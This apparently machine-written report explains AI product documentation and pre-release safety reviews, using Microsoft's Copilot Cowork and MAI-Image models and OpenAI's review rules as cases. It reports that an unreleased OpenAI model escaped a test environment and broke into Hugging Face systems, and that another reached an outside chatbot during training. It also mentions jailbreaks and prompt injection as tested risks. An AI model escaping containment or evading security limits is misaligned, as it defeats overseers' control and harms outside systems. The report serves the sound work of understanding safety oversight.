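# Transparency notes and pre-release safety documentation for AI products

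## What these documents are and who reads them

Companies that release AI products usually publish a document explaining how each product works, what it is for and where it fails. This document is backed by a larger set of internal papers: an assessment of whom the product might harm, test records and a decision to release. Microsoft has published such documents as "transparency notes" since 2019, while other developers publish "model cards" and "system cards". Because these names overlap and companies change them, this report uses "product document" for any public document of this kind. Researchers began the practice voluntarily, but European and Californian law now requires parts of it.

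### One product and its documents

Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft AI agent, which is software that carries out a task in several steps instead of only answering a question. An office worker types a request, and Cowork sends emails, books meetings or writes documents inside Microsoft 365, the company's office suite. Microsoft gave it to early-access customers in late March 2026 and released it generally in June.

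The first document behind a product like this is an impact assessment, an internal form on which the product team records whom the system may affect, how, and what the team will do about it. Development of any generative AI application at Microsoft starts with this form, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), the first of its annual reports on its AI safety programme. Test records come next. Because Cowork can act in a user's name, it also went through an internal review that Microsoft reserves for high-impact uses. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) lists the main risks the reviewers identified. Two were attacks: jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. The others were harmful content and inaccuracy.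 The product team wrote tests for these risks and found "a higher degree of resistance" to them. Microsoft does not say what the resistance was higher than and gives no figures, though the test records presumably contain them.

The public document is Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork, which covers the product's features, intended uses, limitations, tests and safeguards. Microsoft advises against using Cowork for tasks that need guaranteed accuracy without human review, such as legal filings or medical decisions. The card lists nine kinds of safety test, including tests for hate speech and unauthorised actions, but doesn't give scores.

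The Cowork card names two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, and refers readers to Anthropic's system cards for the known limitations of their output. A customer worried about bias in Cowork's drafts therefore has to read documents from both Microsoft and Anthropic, and may need OpenAI's as well. Microsoft's guide to choosing a model in Cowork lists Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 alongside Sonnet 4.6, and the product's release blog, *(Co)work in Progress* by ilyagrebnov (2026), adds the GPT-5.6 family. By default, Cowork selects a model for each task. A small badge in the conversation shows which model produced a response, and users need it to tell which system card applies.

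### Models, platforms and applications

Microsoft sorts its AI technology into three layers that also fit other companies' products. A model is the trained network, such as Claude Opus 4.7 or Microsoft's image generator MAI-Image-2. A platform service is something developers build on, such as Foundry Agent Service, which lets customers make their own agents and give them long-term memory. An application is the product people use, such as Cowork. Agents do not belong to any one layer, because the ability to plan and act can come from any of the three.

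Even when a model is well tested, its test results mostly don't apply to the products built on it. In *Transparency Note Azure Cognitive Services* (2019), which describes a face-recognition component called Face API, Microsoft declined to estimate the accuracy of customers' systems because accuracy depends on the lighting, the camera, the match threshold the customer sets and the people who interpret the output. The consequences of an error also vary. A false match weakens a customer's security if a banking app uses the component at login, but in an app that sorts family photographs it only means a few seconds of scrolling.

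Agents widen the gap between evaluating a model and evaluating a product. A language model can write a harmless email that Cowork then sends to the wrong person. The approval step and the user's permissions prevent this, and neither is part of the model. Microsoft acknowledges that evaluating models one at a time works less well now that products combine several models with tools, data sources and memory.

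Some failures have nothing to do with the underlying model, so even the most thorough system card for that model would not help anyone predict them. For example, outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without the access appearing in the audit log, the record that shows administrators who did what. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence that the fault had harmed customers, and fixed the logging.

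For the same reason, testers work on both the model and the application. Microsoft distinguishes between attacking a model to learn what it can do and how people could misuse it, and attacking an application with its safeguards running to find failures beyond the model.

### The vocabulary of testing

A few terms recur in all these documents. An evaluation is a repeatable test that scores a model or product on a defined measure, such as the share of test prompts that yield a violent image. Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or cause harm in order to discover problems. Microsoft's card for Microsoft 365 Copilot separates it from the systematic measurement of risks. A safeguard is anything a company adds to lower a risk, such as a filter, a limit on permissions, or a dialog box that requires the user's approval. Many filters are classifiers, which automatically sort text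 or images into categories such as allowed and disallowed. Residual risk is the risk that remains when the safeguards are in place.

Microsoft's account of testing MAI-Image-1, an image generator it launched in autumn 2025, illustrates these terms in order. The team first tested the raw model without outside safeguards, and hostile prompts produced some harmful images. It then turned on classifiers that screen both the user's prompt and the finished image. These worked well overall but missed some mild or ambiguous cases, so the team added more detectors. A separate child safety review found that a prompt like "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce images of children even though it didn't mention them. The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would also block some harmless images.

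A product can be safer or less safe than the model inside it, so a test result means little unless the reader knows which safeguards were running. Microsoft judged the remaining risk low for the successor, MAI-Image-2, after staff reviewed more than 2,000 generated images and found "only a very small number" that were potentially harmful, though it does not give the number.

### Where the formats came from

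The early documents were modeled on the electronics datasheet. Every capacitor comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, because small imperfections in one component can matter in a finished circuit. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for datasets used to train and test models. A dataset's creators would answer a long list of questions, including why the dataset was made, what it contains, how it was collected and whether the people in it consented. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating the answers because the questions were partly meant to make the creators stop and think.

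*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, applied the idea to trained models. A model card was meant to be one or two pages long, state what the model was and was not for, and break down its test results by group. The breakdown in their sample card for a smile detector showed that it wrongly labelled older men as smiling far more often than it did other groups. A second sample card covered a classifier for toxic comments, whose first version performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". A later version did better, and Mitchell and colleagues concluded that each new release needs a new card.

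Microsoft's transparency note for its Face API dates from March 2019 and covered more than the model. Microsoft wanted customers to consider the technology, the people and the environment together, and has repeated that idea in almost the same words ever since. Microsoft's *Transparency whitepaper* on Dragon Copilot, a tool that drafts medical notes from recorded conversations between clinicians and patients, counts the people affected by a system as part of the system. By May 2024, the company had published 33 transparency notes.

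The large AI laboratories began publishing system cards, which are longer safety reports that cover a model and its safeguards and appear at or near release. Other companies now draw on these cards in their own documents, as Cowork's card shows.

In 2026 Microsoft began replacing its transparency notes with application cards for finished products and platform cards for the services developers build on. It attributes the change to new regulation, outside research and customers who wanted concrete guidance. It had published 20 of the new cards by the time of that year's annual report. On February 17, Microsoft replaced the transparency note for Microsoft 365 Copilot with an application card, which kept the note's contents. The consumer version of Copilot still has a transparency note, dated November 10 (Microsoft, 2026), which refers business customers to an application card. Readers may therefore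 need to search for a Microsoft product's documentation under either name.

The term "transparency report" can mean different things. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* is a yearly account of the company's whole responsible AI programme. In California law, a transparency report is a document that a developer must publish when it deploys a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general models of its time.

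### Who reads them

Microsoft's *Principles and approach* presents transparency notes as a help to customers deciding whether and how to use a product. Other people read them too, with different questions, and some of those questions need the internal papers. For a product like Cowork they look roughly like this:

| Reader | Question | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Which jobs can our staff give it, and which should we forbid? | Intended uses and limitations in the application card |
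| Developer | How will this component behave inside what I am building? | Platform card; model or system cards |
| User | What do I have to check before I approve an action? | The application card's advice to end users |
| Auditor | What evidence stands behind each statement? | Test records and impact assessment |
| Regulator | Did the company do what the law requires, and did it tell the public the truth? | Internal and public documents, side by side |
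| Researcher | Can I repeat these results, or compare them with another model's? | System card and descriptions of the tests |

Mitchell and colleagues had a similar list of readers but added people affected by a model's decisions, who might use a card to seek a remedy. It is doubtful that the format ever suited this group. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) records a concern that model cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. Someone who gets an email from Cowork sees a label indicating that AI helped write it, but has no particular reason to look for the application card. Microsoft suggests that customers share its documents with the people their systems affect, but leaves that decision to the customers.

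### Complete, true and useful

People who call a product document good or bad may be judging any of three properties, and a document can have one without the others.

Whether a document is complete depends on the list of topics it is expected to cover. Mitchell and colleagues gave model cards nine headings and acknowledged that developers might be unable to fill in the one on training data. Cowork's card has an entry under each of its headings, but although it describes Microsoft's tests of whether the agent picks the right recipients, it doesn't tell buyers how often the agent picks the wrong ones. A complete card can also become incomplete when the product changes. According to ilyagrebnov, by late August 2026 Cowork could operate a user's web browser and start tasks by itself when a certain email arrived, so any card written before those features existed needs revising to cover them.

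It is harder to tell from the text alone whether a document is accurate. Gebru and colleagues wrote that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that any standard format could soon prevent misleading results, deliberate or not, and recommended outside audits as well. Careful reading can still catch some overstated claims. In Cowork's card, Microsoft writes that the agent pauses for approval "before performing any sensitive action". But the same card describes a "Don't ask again" option that lasts for the rest of a conversation, and Microsoft's annual report adds that Cowork needs no further approval if the user's first instructions already gave permission. These exceptions are reasonable, but they make the word "any" inaccurate.

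How useful these documents are depends on who reads them. The Face API note is incomplete by the standard of a model card, which would normally lead with an accuracy figure. Microsoft instead told customers how to get a meaningful figure themselves. They should collect photographs on site of people whose identities they know, include the full range of people the system will be used on, and count both false matches and missed matches. They can then adjust the match threshold until the balance suits their purpose. A bank could follow these instructions. Cowork's card warns that performance "might degrade" on highly complex tasks with many interdependencies, which is surely true but doesn't help a finance department tell whether its twelve-step monthly report is one of them.

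## How a pre-release review is run

Every AI release leaves some residual risk, and a company uses a pre-release review to decide whether to accept it. At Microsoft, the product team registers the release, classifies it by risk and completes an impact assessment. The company then assigns tests and safeguards, reviewers examine the evidence, someone decides whether to approve the release, and the product goes out in stages. In practice, these steps don't always run in order, because a bad test result sends the team back to the safeguards.

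### Registering and sorting a release

The first step is to enter the release in an inventory, because a company can't review a release it doesn't know about. The Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rulebook for AI, has a similar first requirement for any model, platform service or application, which is to "know" the technology. Microsoft says this means working out which capabilities and uses call for extra assessment. An inventory entry is most useful when it names the exact model, the tools the product can call and the person responsible for the product. Otherwise, a change to any of them may go unnoticed.

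The team then answers a few factual questions about the release, and software uses the answers to select the requirements that apply. Microsoft doesn't list the questions, but they might include whether the product can send messages, whether it remembers users between conversations, and whether anyone will use it to make decisions about people. Staff can answer questions like these without training in AI risk. The answers are also harder to fudge than the answer to "How risky is your product?", which would tempt a team with a launch date to understate the risk.

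Every release has to meet core requirements for its layer. Some must also meet requirements for a particular scenario, such as agents, frontier models or chatbots that hold open-ended personal conversations. Microsoft can therefore add rules for a new kind of product without rewriting the Standard. Which requirements apply depends on what the team says about its own product, so Microsoft has added quality checks, but it doesn't say how often they change a result.

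From July 2025 to June 2026, teams at Microsoft submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for pre-release review. Microsoft also reviewed more than 450 cases in its Sensitive Uses programme, which takes a closer look at high-impact uses. That is roughly a quarter of the just over 1,900 cases the programme has processed since 2019. More than 30% of the year's cases involved agents or similar autonomy, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. Among the sectors Microsoft names, these custom systems were most often in healthcare and life sciences. Microsoft doesn't publish the number of releases that reviewers delayed, changed or refused alongside these figures, so readers can't tell from them how strict the reviews were.

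### What triggers a closer review

A product goes to the Sensitive Uses programme if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- **Affect someone's legal status or life opportunities.** Microsoft's example is a system that prioritises access to healthcare.
- **Cause significant physical or psychological injury.** A safety alert system in a factory could do this by failing to raise an alarm.
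- **Restrict or undermine human rights.** Cameras with image recognition in a public space, for instance, could restrict people's right to assemble.

Because the review covers foreseeable misuse, a team can't avoid it by pointing out that it built the product for something else.

Microsoft also labels some uses "restricted" or "unsupported", which are easy to confuse with "sensitive". Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a filing under a voluntary international reporting scheme, defines all three. For a sensitive use, the team has to notify the company's Office of Responsible AI and take additional steps. A restricted use is one on which that office has placed specific limits, typically on development or deployment. An unsupported use is one that Microsoft can foresee but did not design or evaluate the product for, or that it recommends customers avoid.

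Protection against unsupported uses is the weakest, because a customer can ignore a warning in a product document. Sometimes the product itself can enforce the limit. For example, Cowork refuses requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance or to profile people by protected characteristics, so a manager can't easily use it as a personnel system.

New capabilities sometimes arrive before any policy covers them. In 2025 the Office of Responsible AI started an Emerging Technologies programme to give teams early guidance in such cases. Its first subjects included memory and agents that operate a computer.

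### Sorting three invented releases

Suppose an office software company uses Microsoft's criteria and wants to ship three products.

The first is a feature that underlines misspelled words and suggests corrections. It takes no action by itself, and a wrong suggestion wastes a second or two of the user's time. None of the triggers applies, so a routine launch check of the feature's test results is enough. The team still registers the feature and tests, for example, whether it suggests slurs or marks names from some languages as errors.

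The second product ranks job applicants. It clearly meets the first trigger because a low rank can keep someone from getting a job, even though the product may be technically simpler than the spelling feature. The impact assessment has to cover the applicants, who did not choose the product and may not know it exists. Reviewers would ask for results by group and for evidence that a high rank predicts good work. They should also ask what recruiters do with the list. If 300 people apply and a recruiter reads only the top 20 applications, the other 280 applicants gain little from the promise that "a human makes the final decision". The review might well end with a narrower product, such as one that only checks whether applicants hold a required licence.

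The third product, an agent that sends email, is harder to sort. Its purpose is mundane and no trigger obviously covers it, but it is vulnerable to prompt injection, and nobody can reliably recall a sent email. Microsoft put Cowork through a Sensitive Uses review because of its "agentic capabilities", without saying which trigger it met. This is probably because people can use an agent with access to a whole mailbox in many ways, including some that would meet a trigger. Reviewers would spend most of their time on permissions, approvals and prompt injection. If they learned that a personnel department planned to let the agent choose which applicants to reject, they would also have to ask the same questions as for the ranking tool.

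### From risks to tests and safeguards

An impact assessment is useful only if the team builds and tests something in response to each risk. For example, Copilot Health answers questions using a person's health records and wearable data. Its Sensitive Uses review identified two main risks: answers that don't rest on credible sources, and answers that miss important facts about the user. Microsoft illustrates the second with someone who asks about calf pain but doesn't mention a recent long-haul flight. A general answer about sore muscles could be accurate and still dangerous, because long flights raise the risk of a blood clot.

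The team addressed each risk separately. It assessed sources with a published framework for judging the credibility of health information, and it added answer cards by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. It designed the product to ask follow-up questions when facts were missing, such as how long a symptom had lasted. More than 250 clinicians, along with members of the public, then judged the answers for clarity, helpfulness and safety. A reader of the assessment can trace the calf pain problem to a design change and ask to see the test of that change.

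The sorting step also determines who does the testing. At Microsoft, an AI Red Team independent of the product teams attacks the models and products that the company designates as high risk. For everything else, the developers generally do their own red teaming, and Microsoft checks the work during its launch review. The AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, compared with nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews in the year to June 2026. The periods differ and one operation may cover several releases, but most releases evidently ship without an attack by the independent team. This is a sensible use of scarce experts if the sorting is right. If a team wrongly classifies a dangerous product as routine, the testers most likely to find the danger won't test it.

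Microsoft also brings in outside organizations. Over the year, it worked with ten firms on general AI risks and with eight firms and government institutes on severe risks such as biological and cyber weapons.

### Copilot Cowork and release in stages

Cowork's safeguards followed from the risks that the Sensitive Uses team and the AI Red Team identified. The agent works within the user's existing permissions, so it can't open a file that the user can't. It treats outside material with caution and tells the user when it suspects a prompt injection. These measures supplemented the protections already in Microsoft 365 and the approval step for sending or changing content.

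Microsoft left two to three months between Cowork's early-access release in March 2026 and its general release in June, to limit exposure while the team collected feedback and checked that the safeguards worked in real use. Microsoft doesn't name any problems the team found or say what Cowork had to achieve before the wider release. A company that wants the preview to count as evidence should write those conditions down before it begins, such as the highest acceptable rate of emails sent to the wrong person. It should also consider that customers who volunteer for early access are probably more patient and more technical than the average office worker.

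Staged releases can also limit who gets a product. Microsoft opened Copilot Health in May 2026 to selected adults in the United States, the population that had taken part in its user research. It offered MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model, privately to a few customers before a public preview in August. Some products never reach general release. OpenAI offers its strongest capabilities for cyber defence and life sciences only to vetted professionals, because the same capabilities would help an attacker.

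### Who decides and who can stop a release

Microsoft is clearer about who gives advice than about who decides whether to release a product. The Office of Responsible AI guides Sensitive Uses cases, and assessment teams look at test results at each checkpoint. Above them is a Responsible AI Council led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The council holds oversight meetings quarterly, so it can't be deciding thousands of individual releases. Microsoft doesn't explain who settles a disagreement between a product team and its reviewers. For its most capable models, it has committed to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

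Frontier model developers have published more formal rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares such rules and lists recurring elements, including conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, and internal and external oversight.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and external release. A model must pass a safety review before it enters each new stage, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The review before staff use matters because a model can do harm before any customer gets it. Once it leaves the isolated research environment, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI first tests whether the model tries to get around security limits, and replays records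 of past coding sessions to see how it behaves. Before a public release, it runs more tests and reviews the alerts from the internal stage. Its most capable models also go to outside testers.

Most of the evidence is in two reports. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a capabilities report, which assesses whether the model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and a safeguards report, which assesses how well the protections work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads both and recommends whether to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* (Peters, 2024) reports that the board committee can delay a launch. The advisory group therefore can't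 block a release alone, and the board is the only remaining internal check if leadership overrules the group.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to show how the company meets Californian and European requirements, sets out the standard for deploying a model. OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards bring the risk down. It also writes a justification for accepting the remaining risk, including the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has cautiously treated the model as having crossed it. But the final determination is a "holistic judgment", so two careful reviewers could disagree about the same evidence.

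OpenAI used its power to halt development several times in 2026. In July, an unreleased model escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training of its next models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18) links these decisions to the incident and to early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking ability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reported that the company had moved resources to safety work. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold and would need stronger safeguards.

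A second pause followed on September 20, after a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a flaw in the network settings. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI now has a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Later that month, *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), in the newsletter A Moveable Feed, relayed reports that OpenAI had scrapped a planned release after its researchers raised safety concerns. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* was about the same news. If those reports are right, the scrapped release was the clearest of the three examples of a review working as intended, since the two training pauses were at least partly responses to containment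 failures.

These rules may not last long. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have assigned the release decision differently. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 gave it to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. If they decided to go ahead, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors, before acting. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 required a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before the general release of any model that had reached a dangerous capability level. Both companies have since revised these policies, so an auditor should check which version applied on the release date.

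### How a safety case is built

A completed checklist shows that a team ran its tests, but a safety case also has to explain why the results justify the release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) describes safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk" and notes that other safety-critical industries already use them.

The writer begins with a claim specific enough to be wrong. For the invented email agent, "the agent is safe" won't do. A better claim is that the agent, in an ordinary office and with its default settings, will not send confidential material to an outsider without the user's informed approval. The writer then splits this into smaller claims which, if they all hold, make the main one true:

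1. The agent has no way to send a message without going through the approval step.
2. The approval screen shows the real recipient, text and attachments.
3. Users read the screen well enough to catch a serious mistake.
4. Hidden instructions in an email can't alter what the screen shows or approve the message.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Engineers can support the first by inspecting the code and the agent's permissions, and red teamers can test the fourth. For the third, the company has to watch people use the product, preferably late in the day after they have approved many messages. The third claim is likely to be the weakest part of the case, since people get used to clicking "yes". The writer should say so, and either find better evidence or change the design, perhaps by adding a delay before any message leaves the company.

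Next, somebody who did not write the case looks for flaws in it. They might notice that the argument assumes default settings, but users can turn off the approval step with a "Don't ask again" button. The team can then remove the button for messages to outsiders or narrow the claim. The finished case should list the changes that would invalidate it, such as a new model or a feature that lets the agent start work by itself.

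For frontier models this is much harder, because the writer has to argue about abilities that nobody has seen before. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It still thinks structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. That seems right after the events of July, because a safety case written only for the public launch would come too late for a model that can escape during testing.

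### How reviews fail

A team can stay below a threshold by dividing a product into small updates. Memory, browser control and the ability to start a task when an email arrives may each look minor, but together they make an agent that an attacker can instruct from outside and that remembers the instructions. A team may do this unintentionally by shipping features as it finishes them. Outsiders would struggle to detect it because the team's answers to the routing questions are internal. Microsoft's inventories and quality checks should help, and its newer methods for assessing agents cover tools, memory and permissions. The most direct fix is to make the team answer the routing questions for the whole product each time it adds a feature.

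When a launch date is fixed and development runs late, testing is the easiest thing to shorten. In *Openai safety concerns agi*, a 2024 news article, one OpenAI representative acknowledged to the Washington Post that the company had compressed its safety review of GPT-4o, while spokesperson Lindsey Held told the paper that the launch "didn't cut corners". In April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted further reports that OpenAI had cut its review times significantly since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". This is a fair answer for tests that a computer can repeat, but it is less convincing for red teaming by experts, who need time to invent new attacks, or for repairs after a test fails. The pauses in 2026 show that OpenAI will sometimes accept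 a delay, at least after a serious incident.

A reviewer whose manager wants the product to ship has a reason to be lenient. Microsoft's routine releases carry some of this risk because the developers generally do their own red teaming, though someone else sees the results at the launch check. Employees can also report concerns anonymously. At OpenAI, a dispute arose in August 2026 over who assesses catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the responsible team and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders for each risk all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. If so, they don't answer to a product team. Constantin also worried that no single team now sees all the risks together. This concern is harder to dismiss, and an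 outsider can't tell whether Jain's office does this.

Outside evaluators could partly make up for a lack of independence, but they depend on the company for access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive than that.

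Sometimes the company decides to ship first, and the team fills in the forms afterwards to match. These documents may look complete, so an auditor should compare dates. The impact assessment should have been written before the main tests, and the pass marks set before the results came in. The auditor should also look for something the review changed, such as the filter Microsoft tightened after its child safety check of MAI-Image-1. If an assessment lists a dozen risks but led to no changes in the product, the original design may have been unusually careful, but the auditor should ask to see earlier drafts.

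## How test results become claims in a document

A reader should be able to trace a safety claim in a product document back through the work that supports it. The team names a risk, tests for it, records the result, adds or adjusts a safeguard, tests again and then writes a sentence about the risk that remains. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, proposes checking published claims against a similar sequence, from the way harm could happen through the evidence and safeguards to the release decision. Samadi argues that even a serious test can become weak public evidence if the published sentence hides the uncertainty or omits which safeguards were running.

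### MAI-Image from raw model to published sentence

Tests mostly measure the risks that someone has named. Microsoft named explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks for its image generators MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2. This list omits deepfakes of real people, although Microsoft describes them elsewhere in its annual report as a growing problem. Readers therefore can't infer anything about deepfakes from good results on the named risks.

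Before it had a model to test, Microsoft filtered violent images and child abuse imagery out of the training data so that its models would be less likely to learn to draw them in detail. It then tested MAI-Image-1 without its safeguards, using toxic prompts and jailbreaks that hid the request in coded messages or odd phrasing. This test is mainly useful as a baseline for judging the safeguards. To make that comparison, readers need to know how many harmful images the same prompts produced with the safeguards off and on. Microsoft gives neither number and mentions only "a limited set" of harmful images.

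Besides the classifiers, the team used a prompt enhancer, which rewrites a request into a form the generator handles well and lowers the risk somewhat. Testing with Microsoft's own collections of hostile prompts then revealed the mild and ambiguous cases for which the team added detectors.

The team tested the improved filters on a public benchmarking platform, where they blocked more images and the remaining cases were highly ambiguous. This was a sound choice. Retesting on the same prompts would have proved little, because a detector built around twenty known images will probably catch those twenty. But Microsoft doesn't name the platform, so outsiders can't repeat the test or see how another company's generator does on it.

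The last check of MAI-Image-1 dealt with prompts like the trampoline request, which can produce images of children even when the user didn't ask for them. A filter of this kind typically gives each image a score and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more worrying images but also more harmless ones. As an invented example, suppose 100 of a day's million images are worrying. One setting might block 80 of them along with 1,000 harmless images, and a stricter setting might block 95 along with 10,000. Microsoft made this kind of trade-off and defended it by citing the seriousness of harm to children, which is reasonable. But without the real numbers, a shop that sells children's clothes can't tell how many of its product pictures the filter will block.

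MAI-Image-2 began with the same safeguards. Staff reviewed more than 2,000 images from private benchmarking. Microsoft's example of a potentially harmful one is a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Whether that picture counts as a failure depends on the reviewers' instructions, so the instructions can change the result as much as the model can. Such images appeared only sporadically in further tests, which Microsoft took as a sign of random variation rather than a predictable fault.

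Microsoft's low risk rating for MAI-Image-2 applies to the model with its baseline safeguards. Before offering the model on Foundry, its developer platform, Microsoft ran another set of tests, which led it to add classifiers and stricter filtering of images involving children. Bing Image Creator, the consumer product, has its own safeguards, including automated systems that check finished images.

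The weakest part of Microsoft's account is the last step, the wording of the published claims. Microsoft describes the first results with filters as "strong baseline performance" and the potentially harmful images from MAI-Image-2 as "only a very small number". Two images in 2,000 would fit that phrase, and so might twenty. If the sample represented real use, those counts would correspond to 1,000 and 10,000 harmful images per million. Microsoft also writes that the safety system blocked "all sexualized or exploitative content involving children", without giving the number of attempts. "All" is best read as everything of that kind that came up in testing, which is much better evidence after 5,000 attempts than after 50. A buyer who needs rates can look for them in the separate model cards or ask Microsoft.

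### Clinicians as judges

Automated checks are poor at judging whether a medical answer would mislead a worried person, so the Copilot Health team also asked members of the public and its more than 250 clinicians, from over two dozen countries, to review answers. The team ran large automated tests, which clinical and safety experts helped design, and used red teaming to probe unusual cases. Human judges are especially useful for the calf pain problem. A doctor would notice that the product never asked about recent travel, even if an automated check confirmed that every sentence about sore muscles was true.

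The number of clinicians is weak evidence of how well the product did. They made about 1,000 judgments if each read four answers, and about 100,000 if each read 400. Microsoft doesn't publish the number of answers, the scores or the share that clinicians rated unsafe. An average score wouldn't show whether the product is safe either, because a product could score well by giving 99 clear, friendly answers and still tell the hundredth patient to ignore a blood clot.

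Documents that rely on human judges should also report how often the judges agreed, though a simple percentage can mislead. If two doctors read the same 100 answers and each marks ten as unsafe, with no overlap, they agree on 80 answers but not on any of the unsafe ones. Either the instructions were unclear or the cases were hard, and the team has more work to do before it publishes a safety rate.

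### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a team tests 2,000 outputs chosen at random and finds no failures. The product could still fail on other outputs. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 2,000 outputs is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 0.0015, or 0.15%. After *n* tests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

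At a million outputs a day, a failure rate of 0.15% means 1,500 failures a day. That figure is an upper bound rather than an estimate, and at this level of confidence the test can't rule out any lower number, including zero. To support a claim of no more than ten failures a day, the team would need about 300,000 tests without a failure.

The calculation also depends on several assumptions, and real tests often violate them:

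- **The tests resemble real use.** The team has to draw them at random from the requests that the product will actually receive. Prompts that employees made up at their desks don't qualify.
- **The tests are independent.** If the team made ten images from each of 200 prompts, and failures depend mostly on the prompt, it has something closer to 200 tests. The bound rises to 1.5%, or 15,000 failures a day.
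- **The reviewers recognise every failure.** If they miss half, the bound doubles to 0.3%.
- **Nothing changes after the test.** A new model, a weaker filter or a different group of users makes the old figure unreliable.

An upper bound on the failure rate estimated from randomly sampled prompts doesn't cover attackers, because they choose their prompts deliberately. Someone who finds one jailbreak can use it a thousand times and post it online. Teams therefore also need hostile tests, which find more failures per prompt but don't give a rate for ordinary users. A document should report the two results separately, because a 4% success rate for hostile prompts doesn't mean that 4% of customers will see something harmful.

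The 3/*n* shortcut works only when the team found no harmful outputs, so it doesn't apply to the 2,000 images from MAI-Image-2. If the reviewers had found four harmful images in a random sample of that size, the observed rate would be 0.2% and the upper bound about 0.46%. A company could report both figures in one sentence, along with the version and safeguards it tested. This would be less reassuring than "a very small number" but more useful to customers.

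### Why a result may not carry over

Even an accurate rate applies only to what the team tested. The most common mismatch is probably that the document describes a different version or a different set of safeguards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that a company can make a model look less dangerous than it is by reporting only results with safeguards on. If someone later finds a jailbreak, those results no longer show what an attacker can do. Conversely, results from a raw model exaggerate the risk of an application that wraps the model in filters and approval steps. For an agent like Cowork, which can switch between models from different companies, the document should name the model that was running in each test.

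OpenAI's safety report on its o3 model included a version of ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory procedures, that the company had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The change probably achieved this, but scores on the new version aren't comparable with scores on the original. McCaslin and colleagues point out that outsiders can follow such changes only if the developer documents them well.

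Testers often write clearer prompts than users do. They state all the facts, use one language and stop after one question. A user may ask Copilot Health about calf pain in the middle of a long conversation about running shoes. Public benchmarks have another problem because developers can tune a product to prompts they have already seen.

Many teams now have one AI system grade the answers of another, because no company can pay people to read millions of them. Microsoft's researchers found significant gaps in the validity of such grading and of common red teaming measures, and the company acknowledges that these methods can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. If an AI judge catches only 60% of harmful answers, a true failure rate of 1% becomes a reported rate of 0.6%, leaving aside false alarms. The error can be larger when the judge resembles the product's own filter, because both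 may miss the same harmful images, which the test will then count as passes. The usual remedy is to have people grade a sample of the same answers and to publish how often the judge disagreed with them.

### When a model suspects a test

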